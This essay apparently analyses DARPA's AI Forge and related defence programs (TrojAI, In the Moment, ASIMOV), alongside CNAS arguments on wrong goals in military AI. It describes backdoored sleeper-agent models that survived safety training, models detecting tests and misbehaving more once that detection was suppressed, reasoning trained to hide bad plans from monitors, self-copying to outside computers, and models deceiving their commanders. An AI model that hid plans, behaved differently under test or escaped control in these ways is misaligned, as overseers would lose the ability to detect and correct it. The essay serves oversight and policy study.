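Installing spares, a standard remedy for unreliable equipment, also fails when the problem is a wrong goal. Suppose three independent systems each give a wrong answer in 10% of cases, and the operator follows the majority. The majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. But three copies of one model with a wrong goal will all be wrong in the same 10% of cases, so voting doesn't reduce the error rate. CNAS therefore advises agencies with sensitive uses to buy from at least two independent developers. Even that may not be enough if developers train their models in similar ways on similar data.

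### What five defense programs measured

GARD and TrojAI deal with attacks on models. In the Moment and ASIMOV deal with human values in military decisions, and CLARA deals with reasoning that people can verify. IARPA runs TrojAI, and the other four are DARPA programs.

| Program | Aim | Measure or product |
|---|---|---|
| GARD | Defend models against inputs that an attacker has altered to deceive them | Performance on normal and altered inputs, under many kinds of attack |
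| TrojAI | Detect models that an attacker has poisoned with a hidden trigger | How well a detector separates poisoned models from clean ones |
| In the Moment | Build algorithms that decide as trusted people would when experts disagree | How closely the choices match, and whether experts would hand over the decision |
| ASIMOV | Create benchmarks for the ethics of military autonomy | How ethically difficult a situation is, and how ready a system is to act within military values |
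| CLARA | Combine machine learning with automated reasoning | Open-source software that demonstrates the combination |

GARD has the least to do with wrong goals, because a defense against doctored images keeps a system pursuing whatever goal it has, even if that goal is wrong.

TrojAI has the most to offer alignment research. The organizers train a large set of models, poison about half of them and give them all to the teams' detectors. For each model, a detector outputs a probability *p* that the model is poisoned. Its penalty is −ln *p* if the model is poisoned and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean. A detector that always outputs 50% has an average penalty of 0.69. One that outputs 90% gets a penalty of 0.11 if the model is poisoned and 2.30 if it is clean, so confident mistakes incur a large penalty.

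This arrangement solves a problem that alignment researchers also face. Nobody knows for certain what goal an ordinary model has learned, so it is hard to tell whether a method for finding wrong goals works. If researchers plant the flaw themselves, they know what the method should find. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later did this with what it called sleeper agents, language models trained to behave normally until they met a trigger. CNAS recounts that the models passed standard safety evaluations and that further safety training did not remove the harmful behavior. But TrojAI's method may miss a goal that a model learned by accident, because such a goal may have no trigger to find.

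In the Moment is the closest of the five to research on human values. DARPA started it in 2022, following the proposal in Turek's XAI slides to compare a decision-maker's choices with those of reference decision-makers. It concentrates on medical triage. A medic with one unit of blood might have to choose between the soldier with the worst wound and the one most likely to survive. Experienced medics disagree about such cases, so DARPA can't grade an algorithm against a correct answer. It measures how closely the algorithm's choices match those of people whom others trust. This approach allows for the possibility that a competent system might pursue the wrong goal, but a system can match people's choices without sharing their goals. The flight assistant described by Shah and colleagues chose the same flight as Alice in training and still had her preferences backwards.

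DARPA's ASIMOV program, which began in 2024, develops benchmarks for judging autonomous systems but does not build the systems. Its name recalls Isaac Asimov, whose first law of robotics Weld and Etzioni had borrowed thirty years earlier. DARPA based the benchmarks on the Defense Department's own ethical principles, so they can show that a system departs from those principles, but not that the principles leave someone out.

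DARPA funds CLARA because machine learning is hard to verify, which slows its adoption in critical military uses, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. As with Assured Autonomy, a proof that a system meets its specification helps with alignment only to the extent that the specification is right.

### What AI Forge asks for

AI Forge began as an item in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy, says that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behavior hard to predict, and so makes the model difficult to use where lives are at stake. The White House called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and robustness to attack. It also called for the next national research plan to prioritize these subjects and for a hackathon in which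 academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. The item covers opacity and unpredictability but does not mention the possibility that a model has the wrong goals.

In its June 2026 guide for universities, DARPA describes fifteen challenges, five in each of three areas. Under one challenge, it explains that many AI failures are "failures of intent" rather than ordinary software bugs, and attributes these failures to goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization.

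The five interpretability challenges are these:

- Find out which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions, and predict how they will behave under stress. Many current methods show only that a feature and an output go together.
- Trace failures that emerge after a long series of steps, without access to the model's internals.
- Generate explanations automatically for different kinds of users, and keep checking that they are true.
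- Explain why an AI agent took a whole sequence of actions, including how it formed its goals, planned, used tools and updated its memory.
- Evaluate scientific work by AI systems that know more than the people checking it.

DARPA's 2016 XAI solicitation invited techniques that would "rationalize" plausible explanations. DARPA now warns against "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much, which is a clear advance. The request to explain how agents form goals also covers a subject missing from Gunning's six questions for XAI, none of which directly concerned what a machine was trying to achieve.

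The challenge on scientific work is about oversight, and DARPA calls part of what it wants "scalable oversight." Research teams would combine judgments from experts and AI reviewers, test whether the reviewers are reliable, and assemble the evidence so that other scientists could build on the result. One way to test a reviewer is to plant errors. If it catches 40 of 50 planted mistakes, it probably misses about a fifth of the real ones, provided the real ones are similar. But a system that knows more than its checkers may make mistakes unlike any they would think to plant.

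The control challenges are, broadly, to find ways to state goals, keep systems within limits and let people correct them as they become more capable. DARPA also wants models that recognize the limits of their own competence and request help when the stakes are high. That would prevent many accidents, but it might not have helped with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, because the agent was competent at running to the right. That agent needed uncertainty about what people want, as Russell proposed.

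DARPA doesn't apply its concern about goals consistently. One robustness challenge concerns systems that keep learning while in use, like those in the Lifelong Learning Machines program. DARPA states that the benefits of such learning outweigh the risks, and asks for defenses against enemies who corrupt the data. But a system that keeps learning from a badly chosen reward can go wrong even if no enemy corrupts its data.

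### What has come of it so far

Universities responded quickly, and DARPA received nearly 130 replies to its request for information. DARPA had told universities in *AI Forge Program* (2026) to expect several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year.

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, manages the competition, and a council of government sponsors chooses the winners. GovSignals, which runs the program's website, sets out the rules in *About AI Forge*. In the first round, each university could submit one proposal, addressing one challenge, with a budget of up to $1.5 million. Winners demonstrate their results to the council after 12 months.

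In late August 2026, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, although the first round had closed by then. A later version of the home page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, gave 23 October as the date for the next schedule. It listed a second set of challenges but still no awards, though some winners may be negotiating contracts.

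The funding is likely to be modest. If "several" means five projects a year at the first round's funding limit, they would cost up to $7.5 million, somewhat less than the $10 million a year NSF planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The total cost would be higher, since universities leave computing out of the main budget and AI Forge is supposed to give them access to leading companies' models.

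The second list has nine challenges, with assurance as a fourth area. Universities will work on verifying that people can still steer a system after its objectives change, and on checking scientific results that exceed human expertise. A new challenge covers the control of AI systems that do research and development on their own. The home page also lists the federal center that works with DARPA and NSF on the program under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Ten years earlier, a White House committee had advised that concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on policy.

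### Whose intent counts

Raji and Dobbe object that a system can do what its designers want and still harm other people. The objection also applies to operators, and it challenges the argument's first premise. A surveillance program that finds exactly the people its operators are looking for is aligned in the narrow sense, whether those people are spies or journalists.

CNAS attributes the defense department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 partly to different views about how to handle reliability and alignment in military systems. Anthropic wanted its terms to prohibit using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The two sides failed to agree in February, and in March the department's chief technology officer said Claude would "pollute" the defense supply chain.

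Each side could describe its position as a defense of alignment. In the department's view, a model does not do what its operator intends if it might refuse a lawful order because of values its developer gave it. Anthropic could reply that people other than the operator also have a stake in what the model does. Anthropic also argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person. The dispute shows that "what the operator intends" gives little guidance when a developer, a commander and the public want different things, but it doesn't show that reliability and alignment are opposed.

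CNAS mostly takes the operator's side of this question. Its examples of misalignment include a model that inappropriately attempts whistleblowing. Whether an attempt is inappropriate depends on what the operators were doing. A model that reported a war crime would be misaligned only in the narrow sense.

CNAS argues more persuasively that training a model for military work gives it more ways to learn the wrong lesson. Developers have mostly tried to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but military work can require a system to withhold information, deceive an enemy or help people use force. A military model therefore has to learn to do these things only when someone with authority permits it. A model that practices deceiving an enemy could learn to deceive whenever deception achieves its objective, even if that means deceiving its own commanders.

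### When deployment runs ahead of assurance

In January 2026 the defense department decided not to wait for solutions to alignment problems before pursuing an "AI-first" force in every part of the military. It accepted in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department was just starting to look for solutions that month, when DARPA brought together AI companies and government officials to agree on the challenges for AI Forge.

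CNAS notes that the strategy doesn't define "alignment," and much depends on what the term means here. The department's AI office elsewhere defines it as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. By that definition, the department may have been accepting models whose tone or opinions are slightly off. If alignment means that a system pursues its operators' goals, the department was accepting some weapons and planning tools that don't.

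The strategy's claim is also true of some uses and false of others. Suppose fielding a system a year early has a benefit *L*, and the system has a probability *p* of having a wrong goal that will do damage *D*. The expected damage is *pD*, so early fielding is worthwhile on average only if *p* is below *L*/*D*. For a program that drafts routine supply reports, *D* may be no larger than *L*, in which case almost any *p* is acceptable. If *D* is 50 times *L*, as it might easily be for a system that recommends targets, *p* has to be below 2%.

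Someone then has to find out whether *p* is below 2%, which takes time. Suppose testers train the system repeatedly and examine each version for a wrong goal. If the true probability were 2%, the chance of finding no wrong goal in *n* independent versions would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 149. Few developers could afford to train a large model that many times. So officials who say that speed matters more are usually guessing at *p*, and they have decided not to wait for the research that would improve the guess.

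Even a long series of tests may give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested. On some of Anthropic's evaluations in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the model before it. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, it misbehaved more often. DARPA recognizes the problem in AI Forge and asks for evaluations that change conditions suddenly and test for deception and "goal drift".

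Buyers in a hurry can make bad plans harder to detect. CNAS warns that if the government rejects models whose written reasoning contains a bad plan, developers may train the reasoning to look innocent without removing the plan. It recommends exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators, with the access to email and code that the model would have, to test whether the safeguards would stop it.

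A good reply to the worry about haste is that alignment research would speed up deployment. CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military use of AI, because systems are becoming powerful enough to be worth relying on. A commander who can't trust a planning system won't connect it to anything important. DARPA's AI Forge is based on a similar hypothesis, that alignment research can accelerate adoption by industry and government.

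But this reply assumes that commanders wait for the evidence. The same growth in capability means that restrictions sacrifice more usefulness, since a system that can run sophisticated cyber operations is most useful with open access to the internet. CNAS is most concerned about two mistakes that would be hard to undo: a model copying itself to outside computers, and a misaligned model helping to build its successors. In *Frontier AI for National Security*, an August 2026 talk on AI Forge, Marge (2026) placed "recursive self-improvement" alongside two models released that February, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The 2016 national plan had treated recursive self-improvement as a long-term possibility.

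### Did DARPA foresee these problems or borrow the terms?

DARPA's account of its sources strongly suggests that it borrowed the two terms from the alignment literature. Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies attended the January workshop that produced the challenges. DARPA also drew on the AI Action Plan, conversations with the people who wrote it, and advice from NSF and the federal center for AI standards. The Action Plan's research item does not mention wrong goals, so someone at the workshop or in the agencies very probably introduced the terms. NSF is one candidate, since it called for research on unintended objectives in 2023.

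DARPA's definition of goal misgeneralization also suggests that the agency borrowed the idea and changed its meaning. DARPA says this failure occurs when "a learned capability that works during training fails catastrophically" in a new situation. In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, the capability kept working, but the system used it to pursue the wrong goal. DARPA's definition would fit a vehicle that can't find the road in fog, which is the kind of brittleness the agency's managers have complained about since the 1980s. A university could address the problem as DARPA defines it with a model that performs better in unfamiliar conditions, whatever goal the model pursues.

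The mistake may just be loose drafting, since DARPA shows elsewhere in the guide that it understood the problem. It correctly describes internal misalignment as a case where "the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent", and asks for containment that doesn't rely on the agent being trustworthy. DARPA's vocabulary had also changed considerably in a few years. Its earlier *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* described the focus of the AI Forward initiative as "trustworthiness", a word that readers would take to cover wrong goals only if they already had them in mind.

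DARPA could also claim to have foreseen which problems companies will leave unsolved. Marge told an audience of dialogue researchers that the market "will not solve this organically". CNAS partly agrees, arguing that companies competing for customers find it hard to divert scarce researchers and computing to problems that may not hurt them for years. The claim is plausible for needs such as keeping an agent from leaking data between classification levels. It is weaker for interpretability and control in general, because the leading laboratories already spend their own money on those fields, and DARPA drew much of its list from those fields.

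Alignment researchers and their supporters seem to regard AI Forge as a way to get existing work used. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, calls the program a crucial step toward getting alignment research "deployed into government and military applications" and reproduces Marge's letter to universities.
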